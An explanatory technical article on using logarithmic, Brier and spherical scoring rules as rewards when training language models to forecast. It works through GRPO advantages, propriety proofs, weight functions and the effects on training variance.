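# Logarithmic, Brier and spherical scoring rules as reinforcement-learning rewards for forecasts

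## How a forecast becomes a reward

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists developed such rules to grade statements like "70% chance of rain", and economists adopted them to get people to report what they really believe. More recently, researchers have used them to train language models. The model states a probability that some event will happen, and its score after the outcome becomes a reward in reinforcement learning, the family of training methods that make a model's better-rewarded outputs more frequent.

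The logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules are the classic candidates. All three are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest average score only by reporting the true probability. They still give quite different scores to the same forecast. S(p, y) is the score, where p is the probability given to "yes" and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Higher scores are better here, as suits a reward, though some authors treat S as a penalty to minimize.

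### One question in training

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on thousands of forecasting questions. One was whether the Trump administration would officially suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The question had a cutoff date of January 15, 2026, and the model received only news published on or before that day. For a similar question about a ceasefire in Ukraine, the prompt contained the exact conditions for a "yes" and summaries of ten recent articles. The instructions told the model to take established facts in the articles as true, to treat experts' predictions only as evidence, and to widen its uncertainty where the context was thin. The model then wrote out its reasoning and ended with a number between 0 and 1. A program extracted that number, which was the only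 part of the text that affected the score.

Training uses questions whose outcomes are already known, so the model being trained must be limited to the information a forecaster would have had before the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to do this. The predictor sees only material from before the question's cutoff date, while the resolver reads later sources and records whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the forecast and does not change during training, so its mistakes add noise to the rewards, but the predictor cannot raise its reward by influencing the resolver's judgment. All the training events also resolved after the predictor's own knowledge cutoff, because a model that had read about an outcome during its original training could recall it instead of forecasting it.

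Information about the future can also leak into training in other ways. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took questions from the betting site Polymarket, picked a random prediction date while each market was open, and supplied headlines from before that date. They trained on the questions once, in chronological order, and found that further passes made the model overfit severely, because it had in effect already learned what happened later.

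### From score to update

A language model samples its text, so the same prompt produces different answers on different tries. Each sampled answer, including its reasoning and final probability, is called a rollout. *Future-as-Label* used four rollouts per question, and the later comparison of scoring rules used eight. Each rollout gets its own score against the same outcome.

Suppose four rollouts on the tariff question end in 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the reward is the Brier rule, −(p − y)². (These numbers are made up for the arithmetic.)

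| Forecast | Reward if yes | Advantage if yes | Reward if no | Advantage if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 | −0.285 | −0.01 | +0.115 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.115 | −0.04 | +0.085 |
| 30% | −0.49 | +0.035 | −0.09 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.365 | −0.36 | −0.235 |

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus a baseline. The baseline here is the mean reward of the four rollouts, which is −0.525 if the answer is yes and −0.125 if it is no. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

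The method that does this is the policy gradient. For each rollout, the training program computes the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that exact text more probable. It multiplies the direction by the advantage and takes a small step:

change in parameters = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log(probability of the rollout)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sums up the idea as maximum likelihood weighted by reward. The model trains on its own answers as it would on example texts, except that good answers count for more and bad ones count negatively.

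Subtracting the baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without biasing it. Every Brier reward is zero or below, so without a baseline even an excellent forecast would become slightly less likely each time it was sampled, and better forecasts would be favoured only on balance over many updates. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a short proof that the subtraction adds no bias. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, and the gradient of 1 is zero, so a constant multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero.

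The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so it isn't quite constant with respect to that rollout. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, shows that using this mean gives the same advantage as using the mean of the *other* rollouts, up to a fixed factor. With eight rollouts that factor is 8/7, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

Using the group for the baseline is the main idea of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used in most of this work. Earlier methods usually trained a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a prompt would yield. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO removes the critic, which is typically as large as the model itself. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO, the variant Turtel and colleagues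 chose for their comparison of rules, omits this division so that the reward keeps its own scale.

The program uses the scoring rule only to score each finished rollout and never differentiates it with respect to p. Each rollout's advantage depends on how its score differs from the scores of the other rollouts. If all four forecasts had been 30%, all four advantages would have been zero and the question would have contributed nothing, however wrong 30% was.

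Turtel and colleagues point out in *Future-as-Label* that maximizing a log-score reward is, in expectation, the same as maximizing the likelihood of the outcomes, which is also the goal of supervised training. But unlike ordinary supervised training, the update applies the same advantage to every word of the rollout, so when a forecast scores badly by chance, the sound argument behind it becomes less likely too.

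### Why the true probability wins

A single outcome is an unreliable training signal. In the table, a "yes" reinforces the 60% rollout by far the most, even if 30% was the right forecast on the evidence. A proper scoring rule can correct this only over many questions.

"True probability" here means the share of cases with this kind of evidence that end in yes. Call it q. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every q, the expected score is highest at p = q and nowhere else. For the Brier rule the proof takes two lines:

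expected reward = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is largest, at zero, only when p equals q.

The same calculation applies to the four rollouts. If q is 30%, weighting the two advantage columns by 0.3 and 0.7 gives average advantages of −0.005 for the 10% forecast, +0.025 for 20%, +0.035 for 30% and −0.055 for 60%. The closer a forecast is to 30%, the higher its average advantage. Individual outcomes still push the model the wrong way much of the time, and the average advantage is much smaller than the variation around it. For example, the 60% rollout has an advantage of +0.365 if the event happens and −0.235 if it doesn't, but an average of only −0.055.

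Simpler rewards lack this property. Suppose the reward is 1 when the forecast falls on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes 55% expects a reward of 0.55 whether they say 55% or 99%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, classify this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest forecast maximizes the expected score but so does any other forecast on the same side of 50%. In training, a 55% rollout and a 99% rollout would always get the same advantage, so nothing in the reward would keep the model from drifting to the extremes.

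The right-or-wrong rewards normally used to train models on mathematics have a related weakness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a reward gives a confident correct answer and a lucky guess the same score. They trained a model this way on trivia-style questions, then asked it for its confidence on six other question sets. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the model without this training. This differs from the 55% problem because their reward did not score the stated confidence.

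A reward equal to the probability given to what happened is worse, even though it distinguishes 55% from 99%, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 55% chance does best by reporting 100%. If she reports p, her expected reward is 0.55p + 0.45(1 − p), or 0.45 + 0.10p, which is highest at p = 1. Reporting 55% earns 0.505 on average, and reporting 100% earns 0.55. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this linear score as an example of an intuitively appealing but improper rule.

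### The three rules

The linear score is a useful starting point for the proper ones. Let r be the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so that r = p after a yes and r = 1 − p after a no. Each of the three rules applies a nonlinear function to r so that exaggerating a forecast no longer raises the expected reward.

| Rule | Reward | Range | Reward for a 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
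| Logarithmic | ln r | minus infinity to 0 | −0.69 |
| Brier | −(p − y)², the same as −(1 − r)² | −1 to 0 | −0.25 |
| Spherical | r / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0 to 1 | 0.71 |

Glenn Brier's rule, which he published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, is the oldest. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

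I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic rule in 1952. Greenberg (2018) explains in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* that, if the questions are independent, the sum of a forecaster's log scores is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the full set of outcomes that occurred. The logarithmic rule is the only one of the three with no lower limit, and a forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Training programs therefore clip probabilities before scoring them. With the limits of 0.001 and 0.999 that Turtel and colleagues used, the worst possible log score is about −6.9.

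The spherical rule comes from the psychologist Roby. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) date it to 1965 in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, while Waghmare and Ziegel date it to 1964. If the forecast is drawn as an arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p) and the outcome as an arrow along one of the two axes, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends on the direction of the forecast arrow and not on its length.

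That all three are strictly proper follows from one picture. Let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports the true probability q. For the Brier rule G(q) is −q(1 − q), for the log rule it is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and for the spherical rule √(q² + (1 − q)²). Each of these curves bends upward everywhere; in mathematical terms, each is strictly convex. Now let someone report p when the truth is q. The expected score works out to

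G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

where G′ is the slope of the curve. This is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. A strictly convex curve lies above all its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so the misreport always scores less than G(q). Gneiting and Raftery prove the converse as well, with some technical conditions: every strictly proper rule arises from a strictly convex curve in this way. There are accordingly as many strictly proper rules as there are such curves, and these three are simply the best known.

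### Rescaling a rule

The zero point and unit of a scoring rule are arbitrary, so the last column of the table does not show that the spherical rule is more favorable to an undecided forecaster than the other two. If S is strictly proper, so is aS + b for any positive number a and any b that does not depend on the forecast, though b may depend on the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel call two such rules equivalent. For example, Shao and colleagues write a Brier score that equals 1 − 2(p − y)² for a yes-or-no question, which is the table's rule doubled and raised by 1.

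In group-relative training, the added term b has no effect. Every rollout on a question has the same outcome, so b is the same in each reward and subtracting the group mean removes it. The multiplier a remains, so doubling the reward doubles every advantage, which in a plain gradient step is the same as doubling the learning rate. Common optimizers such as AdamW undo much of a uniform rescaling because they divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, but other quantities in the training setup stay fixed. In their Polymarket work, Turtel and colleagues capped the size of the gradient, penalized the model for diverging from a reference version of itself, and deducted reward for gibberish. If the forecast reward were twice as large, the same deduction for gibberish would be half as large relative to it.

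The reward for an answer with no readable probability also depends on the rule's scale. In their comparison of rules, Turtel and colleagues gave such answers 0 under the spherical rule, −1 under Brier and −8 under the log rule, so that they never beat a valid forecast. They acknowledge that such an answer then falls further below the group average under some rules than under others, though these answers were too rare to matter much. Because the scales differ, a 0.1 rise in training reward under one rule is not comparable to a 0.1 rise under another, so comparing two trained models requires scoring both with the same rule.

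Rescaling does not account for all the differences, however. In the earlier example of four rollouts, when the event happens, the rollout that forecast 30% has an advantage of +0.20 under the log rule, +0.035 under Brier and −0.001 under the spherical rule. The log rule therefore makes that rollout clearly more likely, while the spherical rule leaves its probability almost unchanged. Rescaling cannot explain the change of sign, because it multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive factor.

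Strict propriety concerns the average score over unlimited cases for a forecaster free to report any probability. A training run falls well short of these conditions. The comparison by Turtel and colleagues ran for 200 updates with a batch size of 32, enough to cover at most 6,400 of the 7,076 training questions, each with a single outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that proper rules lead to different estimates when data are finite, and that they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even when data are unlimited. A model partway through training is an imperfect forecaster, and may well still be one when the run stops. The choice between the three rules can therefore matter in a finite training run, even though they all have the same optimum.

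## What each rule charges for the same error

A forecast of 49% for an event whose true probability is 50% is one percentage point too low, and so is a forecast of 1% when the true probability is 2%. Under the Brier rule, both errors reduce the expected score by the same amount. Under the log rule, the second error reduces it by about twenty times as much as the first, and under the spherical rule by less than half as much. Each rule's weight function, which depends on the probability, accounts for these differences.

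### The weight function

Suppose a forecaster raises a forecast p very slightly. If the event happens, the score rises at the rate S′(p, 1), the slope of the "yes" score. If it doesn't, the score falls, and S′(p, 0) is negative. With a true probability of q, the expected score changes at the rate

q S′(p, 1) + (1 − q) S′(p, 0)

A strictly proper rule has its highest expected score at p = q, so for a smooth rule this rate must be zero there. That gives

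p S′(p, 1) = −(1 − p) S′(p, 0)

The two slopes are therefore not independent. Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) leaves one quantity that they share, the weight w(p):

S′(p, 1) = (1 − p) w(p)

S′(p, 0) = −p w(p)

The weight is also the second derivative of the convex curve G from the previous section. It determines the whole rule except for constants, which group-relative training subtracts anyway.

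The log score after a yes is ln p, with slope 1/p, so its weight w(p) is 1/(p(1 − p)). The Brier score after a yes is −(1 − p)², with slope 2(1 − p), so its weight is 2 at every probability. The spherical score after a yes has slope (1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2), so its weight is (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2).

| Forecast | Log weight | Brier weight | Spherical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |
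| 30% | 4.8 | 2 | 2.26 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 1% | 101 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 2 | 1.00 |

The weights above 50% mirror those below it, so 99% has the same weight as 1%. Since each rule's scale is arbitrary, only the ratios within a column are meaningful. The log weight at 1% is 25 times its value at 50%, while the spherical weight at 1% is only about a third of its value at 50%. Relative to the middle, the spherical rule therefore gives less weight to errors near 0 and 1 than Brier does. It doesn't fall between the log and Brier rules, though this is hard to see from its formula.

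### What the weight means for decisions

*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) gives the weight function a practical meaning. A city might close a mountain road whenever the forecast probability of a landslide exceeds 1%. That threshold makes sense if leaving the road open during a landslide is 99 times as bad as closing it when there is no landslide. More generally, a threshold of c suits someone whose loss is c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss.

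Buja and colleagues explain that every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of such decision losses over all thresholds c between 0 and 1, with weight w(c) on threshold c. They credit the underlying theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, to Savage, and in its most general form to Schervish. A forecast loses score to the extent that it would have misled the people who rely on it, each with their own threshold.

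The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, so those between 0.1% and 1% carry 0.9% of the weight. The log rule gives those same thresholds as much weight as all the thresholds between 50% and 91%. Buja and colleagues see this as a "heavy reliance on extreme probability estimates" that has caused trouble in logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes.

Buja and colleagues advise choosing a rule that puts most of its weight near the threshold that matters for the application. They expect this to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, that cannot get all the probabilities right at once. Flexible models have less to gain. Large language models are very flexible, but they still have errors after a short training run, so the argument may apply to them in a weaker form. The harder problem is that someone training a general-purpose forecaster usually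 has no single threshold in mind. For those who do, Buja and colleagues supply the beta family, a set of rules with adjustable weights. Turtel and colleagues later tried two of these rules as rewards.

### The expected loss from a wrong probability

The expected loss from reporting p when the truth is q is the score that an honest forecaster would expect minus the score that this report earns on average. From the two slopes above, the loss grows at the rate (p − q) w(p) as the report moves away from q. Adding up these increments gives

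expected loss = the integral of |t − q| w(t) over all t between q and p

A person whose threshold t lies between the report and the true probability q acts when they should not, or fails to act when they should. This mistake produces an average loss of |t − q|, which is weighted by w(t). People with thresholds outside the interval make the same decision they would have made with the true probability. For small errors, the integral of the weighted loss is roughly half the weight times the squared error.

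For the three rules the integral has a closed form:

| Rule | Expected loss from reporting p when the truth is q |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |
| Brier | (p − q)² |
| Spherical | √(q² + (1 − q)²) × (1 − cos θ) |

The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard information-theory measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second is the squared distance between report and truth. In the third, θ is the angle between the vectors (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q).

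All three are Bregman divergences, meaning gaps between a convex curve such as G and its tangent line. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, points out that the same number has several interpretations. It is the expected score a forecaster loses by lying or by making an honest mistake. It is also the value of new information, because evidence that moves her from p to a better-informed q raises her expected score by exactly this amount. For reinforcement learning, the useful interpretations are the loss from honest mistakes and the value of information, since the model has no private belief to hide in the sense that a paid expert does, and the reward has to give better-informed answers a higher expected score.

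Most Bregman divergences change when the true and reported probabilities are swapped. Under the log rule, the expected penalty is 0.0141 for reporting 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, but 0.0067 for reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.1%. Neyman notes that the squared distance behind the Brier rule is the only exception, up to rescaling.

### Small probabilities

The next table compares a 0.9-percentage-point error near zero with an error of the same size in the middle of the scale.

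| Rule | Truth 1%, report 0.1% | Truth 50%, report 49.1% | First loss ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.0141 | 0.00016 | 87 |
| Brier | 0.000081 | 0.000081 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.000041 | 0.000115 | 0.36 |

The log entry in the first row is 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0230 − 0.0090. Both Brier entries are 0.009². For the spherical rule, the arrows for 1% and 0.1% are about half a degree apart, so the cosine of the angle between them is very close to 1.

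Most people would regard the two errors as very different. An insurer who puts an event's probability at 0.1% when it is really 1% charges a tenth of the right premium, whereas hardly any decision depends on the difference between 49.1% and 50%. Of the three rules, the log rule has penalties that come closest to reflecting this difference.

When the correct probability is 1%, answering 0.1% lowers the Brier reward by an average of 0.000081 per question. Answering 60% when 50% is correct lowers it by 0.01, or 123 times as much. A model trained on the Brier reward can therefore finish with very good scores while its small probabilities are off by a factor of ten, because correcting them would barely increase its reward. The imbalance is greater with the spherical reward, where the 60% answer loses about 335 times as much as the 0.1% answer. With the log reward, it loses only about one and a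 half times as much.

Neyman writes that the log score makes sense for a buyer of forecasts who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it gives the expert a reason to think carefully before reporting a tiny probability.

Even the log rule penalizes errors about very rare events only slightly in absolute terms. Understating a small probability q by a factor of ten adds about 1.4q to the expected loss under the log rule and 0.81q² under Brier. If q falls from 1% to 0.1%, the log penalty shrinks by a factor of about ten, to 0.0014, and the Brier penalty by a factor of a hundred, to less than one millionth. The log penalty is roughly proportional to how often the event happens, which is a reasonable standard. Learning rare probabilities from few events is a separate problem.

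Turtel and colleagues used a floor of 0.1%. Every rule has a weight of zero below that floor, so even their log reward was the same for forecasts of 0.1% and 0.01%.

### Too high or too low

The rules also differ in how they penalize two errors of equal size on opposite sides of the true probability. Suppose an event has a probability of 10%, and one forecast gives it 5% and another 15%.

| Rule | Report 5% | Report 15% |
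|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.0207 | 0.0109 |
| Brier | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Spherical | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that this pattern is general. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the log rule gives the better average score to the one closer to 50%, which has higher entropy. The spherical rule gives the better score to the one farther from 50%, and the Brier rule scores them equally. The proof requires that neither forecast be 0 or 1. It excludes a true probability of 50%, where the two errors are mirror images and all three rules score them equally.

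The weight function shows why. The 5% forecast misleads people whose thresholds lie between 5% and 10%, and the 15% forecast misleads those between 10% and 15%. The log rule gives more weight to the lower band, so it penalizes the 5% forecast more than the 15% forecast, while the spherical rule does the opposite. Machete's argument for the spherical rule is geometric. All binary forecasts lie on the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the rule measures angles from the origin. Equal steps along that line cover larger angles near its middle, the point closest to the origin, than toward its ends. From 10%, the step down to 5% covers 3.3 degrees and the step up to 15% covers 3.7.

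The log rule can also favor the sharper forecast. If both forecasts are too close to 50%, the sharper one is nearer the truth and gets the higher score. Machete also shows that when the errors differ in size, a sharp forecast scores better if it is accurate enough. In the example, reports of about 6.2% and 15% have the same expected log loss, so the log rule penalizes an error of 3.8 points on the confident side as much as one of 5 points on the cautious side. Any forecast between 6.2% and 10% beats 15%.

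For Machete, choosing a scoring rule therefore amounts to "deciding preferred departures" from the truth. He recommends the spherical rule for inflation forecasts, because overstating the chance of extreme inflation could start a rush to buy before prices rise. He recommends the log rule for drought forecasts in Britain, because understating the chance of a drought could leave water companies too relaxed about usage. The second recommendation is better supported, because the log rule's penalties differ more. When the true probability is 10%, the log rule penalizes the low forecast 1.9 times as much as the high one, while the spherical rule penalizes the high forecast only 1.2 times as much as the low one. Both recommendations also depend on the event being unlikely. If its probability is 90%, the log rule penalizes overstatement more.

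In training, these preferences appear in the average advantages. For example, a question might have a true probability of 10% and two rollouts, one ending in 5% and the other in 15%. Under the log reward, the 15% rollout has an average advantage of about +0.005 and the 5% rollout −0.005, so training on many such questions shifts the model toward the more cautious answer. Under Brier, both averages are zero. Under the spherical reward, the 5% rollout has the higher average advantage, but by less than 0.0002. If the group also contained a rollout at 10%, it would have the highest average advantage under all three rules, so the asymmetry matters only while the model is still choosing among wrong answers. Machete has this situation in mind when he quotes Savage's remark that criteria for choosing among scoring rules have to come from how real forecasters fall short of the ideal.

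### Which rule buys the most precision

The comparisons so far take the error as given, but a reward might also affect the size of the error by making it more or less worthwhile to gather more evidence. Neyman, George Noarov and Matt Weinberg studied this using a model of a coin whose chance of heads is unknown and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An expert may flip the coin as often as she likes today, at a fixed cost per flip. She then states a probability of heads, and a proper scoring rule pays her according to how the coin lands tomorrow. Neyman has weather forecasting in mind, where running another simulation of the atmosphere is like paying for another flip.

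After n flips, one more flip raises the expected score by about p(1 − p) w(p) / (2n²). The expert stops when this gain drops below the cost of a flip, so the number of flips is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p) w(p). For the log rule, p(1 − p) w(p) equals 1 at every p, so the expert flips a biased coin as many times as a fair one. If a coin has a 1% chance of heads, the expert flips it about a fifth as many times as a fair coin under the Brier rule, and about an eighth as many times under the spherical rule.

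More flips mean a smaller error. Neyman and his colleagues turned this into an incentivization index:

index = the integral from 0 to 1 of (x(1 − x) / w(x))^(ℓ/4) dx

Here ℓ sets how error is measured. With ℓ = 1 the index tracks the average absolute error of the expert's report, with ℓ = 2 it tracks the average squared error, and larger values give more weight to the largest errors. A lower index means a smaller error when the cost per flip is low enough. The theorem covers only the limit as that cost goes to zero, but simulations with higher costs gave qualitatively the same results. To put the rules on a common scale, Neyman sets the average score to 0 for an expert who always says 50% and to 1 for an expert who knows the coin's bias exactly.

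The next table shows how close each rule comes to the best possible rule for each measure, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Power of the error (ℓ) | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| 16 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| 64 | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.995 |

The ranking reverses from top to bottom because, under a fixed budget, a rule that gains precision in one place loses it in another. On Neyman's common scale, the weight at 50% is about 21 for the log rule, 24 for Brier and 27 for the spherical rule. At 1%, the weights are about 523, 24 and 10. Compared with Brier, the log rule cuts the expert's average squared error on a 1% coin to about a fifth, but raises it by about 8% on a fair coin. An average over all coins favors the log rule because it reduces error so much near 0% and 100%. But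 the biggest errors occur with coins near 50%, where outcomes are most variable, so a measure dominated by the biggest errors favors the spherical rule, which has the most weight there.

For absolute and squared error, the measures that people use, the log rule ranks first and the spherical rule last. The Brier rule isn't the best way to get a small squared error, even though it is itself a squared error. It measures the penalty for an error after the expert has made it, while the index also depends on how much effort the rule induced beforehand.

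The rule with score −√((1 − r)/r), where r is again the probability given to what happened, puts even more weight at the extremes than the log rule and does slightly better still at ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 2. Buja and colleagues call this rule "boosting loss", after the machine-learning method from which they derived it, and consider it riskier than log loss for fitting linear models because it depends so heavily on extreme estimates. Both judgments can be right, because Neyman's expert interprets her evidence perfectly and only has to decide how much to gather, so a heavy weight near 0 and 1 makes her more careful there. When a linear model has the wrong shape, the heavy weight instead distorts its other estimates to accommodate a few extreme ones.

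The result also depends on how effort is modeled. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), the forecaster either makes an effort or doesn't, and the best rule is V-shaped. Its expected-score curve G is two straight lines, with all the weight at the probability where they meet. The quadratic rule can perform much worse in this setting. But the V-shaped rule, like the zero-one score, is useless for training a forecaster to give exact probabilities.

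Language-model training doesn't closely resemble either setup. In the comparison by Turtel and colleagues, the model received a fixed set of news summaries, and longer reasoning did not reduce its reward. About 27% of the training questions resolved to yes, so the true probabilities were presumably not spread evenly between 0 and 1. But as in the coin model, the gain from one more piece of evidence is proportional to p(1 − p) w(p). When the probability is near 1%, a rollout that extracts slightly more from the summaries than other rollouts has a noticeably higher expected log reward, but almost the same expected Brier or spherical reward.

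## Unbounded log penalties, gradient variance and training stability

Log loss is the usual objective for training classifiers and for teaching language models to predict the next word. It has a poorer reputation as a reward for forecasting, and some teams have preferred the Brier rule because its scores are bounded. Log loss behaves differently in the two settings because supervised training uses its gradient, whereas reinforcement learning uses its value.

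### The slope and the value

A classifier usually computes its probability from a single number z, the logit or log-odds, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Supervised training differentiates the score with respect to z. Since p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as z moves, the slopes from the previous section give

slope with respect to z = (y − p) × w(p) × p(1 − p)

For the log rule, w(p) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the slope simplifies to y − p, which always lies between −1 and 1. For the Brier rule, the slope is 2p(1 − p)(y − p), which approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The next table covers the case where the event occurs.

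| Forecast | Log score | Log slope | Brier slope | Spherical slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10% | −2.3 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

In supervised training, the log score is better behaved than the Brier score. The log score has no lower limit, but it falls almost linearly in the logit z, so its slope never exceeds 1. A classifier that gave 0.1% to something that happened gets a correction close to that maximum. Under Brier the correction is 500 times smaller, so a confidently wrong classifier can stay wrong for a long time.

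When a language model writes "0.1%" at the end of its reasoning, the log score affects the update through the advantage, not through the slope of the score with respect to the forecast. If the event happens, the score of −6.9 therefore enters the advantage at full size.

There is a case in which the two approaches meet. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options and can learn by sampling one of them. The reward is 1 for a correct option and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability that the model gave to the sampled option. If p_k is the probability of option k, and d_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, the average update is the sum over all options of

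(d_k − p_k) × gradient of p_k

Differentiating half the Brier score, −½ Σ (p_k − d_k)², directly gives exactly this gradient, because the reward d_k − p_k is the derivative of that score with respect to p_k. With a group baseline, the two gradients differ only by a factor of (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of samples in the group. Sampling evidently did little harm in three runs with different random seeds. This reinforcement learning reached 71.6%, 71.7% and 71.7%, compared with 71.3%, 72.6% and 72.0% for a supervised loss, and its calibration error was lower each time.

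Sampling is unnecessary, however, when a model outputs its probabilities directly and the correct answers are available. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train a model to route court documents, using a proper scoring rule as the loss. They argue that this has the same optimum as using the rule as a reward with policy gradients, without the policy gradient's variance. A forecaster that reasons in words first can't rely on this method alone, because the score isn't differentiable through a sampled chain of reasoning.

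### Eight rollouts on one question

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question about an unlikely event: 0.1%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 10%. The table shows the advantage of each rollout for both outcomes.

| Forecast | Log, yes | Brier, yes | Spherical, yes | Log, no | Brier, no | Spherical, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −3.33 | −0.085 | −0.047 | +0.046 | +0.0029 | +0.0017 |
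| 2% | −0.33 | −0.048 | −0.028 | +0.026 | +0.0026 | +0.0015 |
| 3% (twice) | +0.08 | −0.028 | −0.017 | +0.016 | +0.0021 | +0.0012 |
| 5% (twice) | +0.59 | +0.010 | +0.004 | −0.005 | +0.0005 | +0.0003 |
| 8% | +1.06 | +0.066 | +0.038 | −0.037 | −0.0034 | −0.0020 |
| 10% | +1.28 | +0.103 | +0.062 | −0.059 | −0.0070 | −0.0044 |

As before, only comparisons within a column are meaningful. If the event happens, the 0.1% rollout's negative advantage is ten times as large as the 2% rollout's under the log rule, but less than twice as large under the Brier and spherical rules, which give the two forecasts similarly poor scores.

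The 0.1% forecast also changes the advantages of the other seven rollouts. Its log score of −6.9 lowers the group mean so much that the two 3% rollouts end up slightly above it, and training makes them more likely even though the event happened. Without the 0.1% rollout, their advantage would have been −0.40. Under the Brier and spherical rules, the 3% rollouts stay below the mean even with the 0.1% rollout in the group.

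If the event doesn't happen, all the advantages are small and the lowest forecast does best. The 0.1% rollout therefore usually gains a little, but loses a lot on the rare occasions when the event happens. Its loss is 73 times its gain under the log rule, 29 times under Brier and 27 times under the spherical rule. Proper scoring rules need this asymmetry, since a rare large penalty has to balance frequent small rewards for extreme forecasts, but it means that much of the training signal from the log reward comes in occasional large updates.

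### Is the log reward noisier?

The usual explanation for trouble with the log reward is that its unbounded scores raise gradient variance. Turtel and colleagues used a version of this argument in their Polymarket work, where they trained without standardization. They wrote that Brier scores lie between 0 and 1, which caps the variance of the rewards and makes omitting standardization much less risky.

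How hard it is to learn from a reward depends on the size of the average update relative to its variation. Variance alone doesn't measure this, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the average update by ten. The range of the reward doesn't measure it either. A log score with probabilities floored at 0.001 also lies between −1 and 0 once it is divided by 6.91.

When the rollouts are close together, this ratio is the same for every proper rule. Let their mean forecast be p, and let one rollout differ from it by a small amount d. Its advantage is then approximately

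d × (y − p) × w(p)

If the true probability is q, then y − p has a mean of q − p and a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage divided by its standard deviation is therefore, apart from the sign of d,

(q − p) / √(q(1 − q))

The weight w(p) cancels, so the ratio is the same under the log, Brier, spherical and any other proper rule. If the true probability is 10% and the rollouts cluster around 15%, the ratio is 0.05/0.3 in size, or about one sixth. It then takes about 36 such questions for the average effect to be as large as its standard error.

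The cancellation extends beyond outcome noise. For a tight group, the whole update from one question points in the same direction under every rule, including the part that comes from accidental wording in the sampled answers. The choice of rule affects only how much that question counts relative to others.

Log loss is also well behaved when the group's forecasts are close together. Small differences in probability are p(1 − p) times the corresponding differences in log-odds, so the advantage under the log rule is roughly (y − p) times the difference between the rollout's log-odds and the group's mean. The factor y − p is the same bounded slope as in supervised training, so log advantages become very large only when one rollout is far from the rest in log-odds. In the example, the 0.1% forecast is 3.4 units below the group's mean log-odds, while all the others are within 1.4 units of it.

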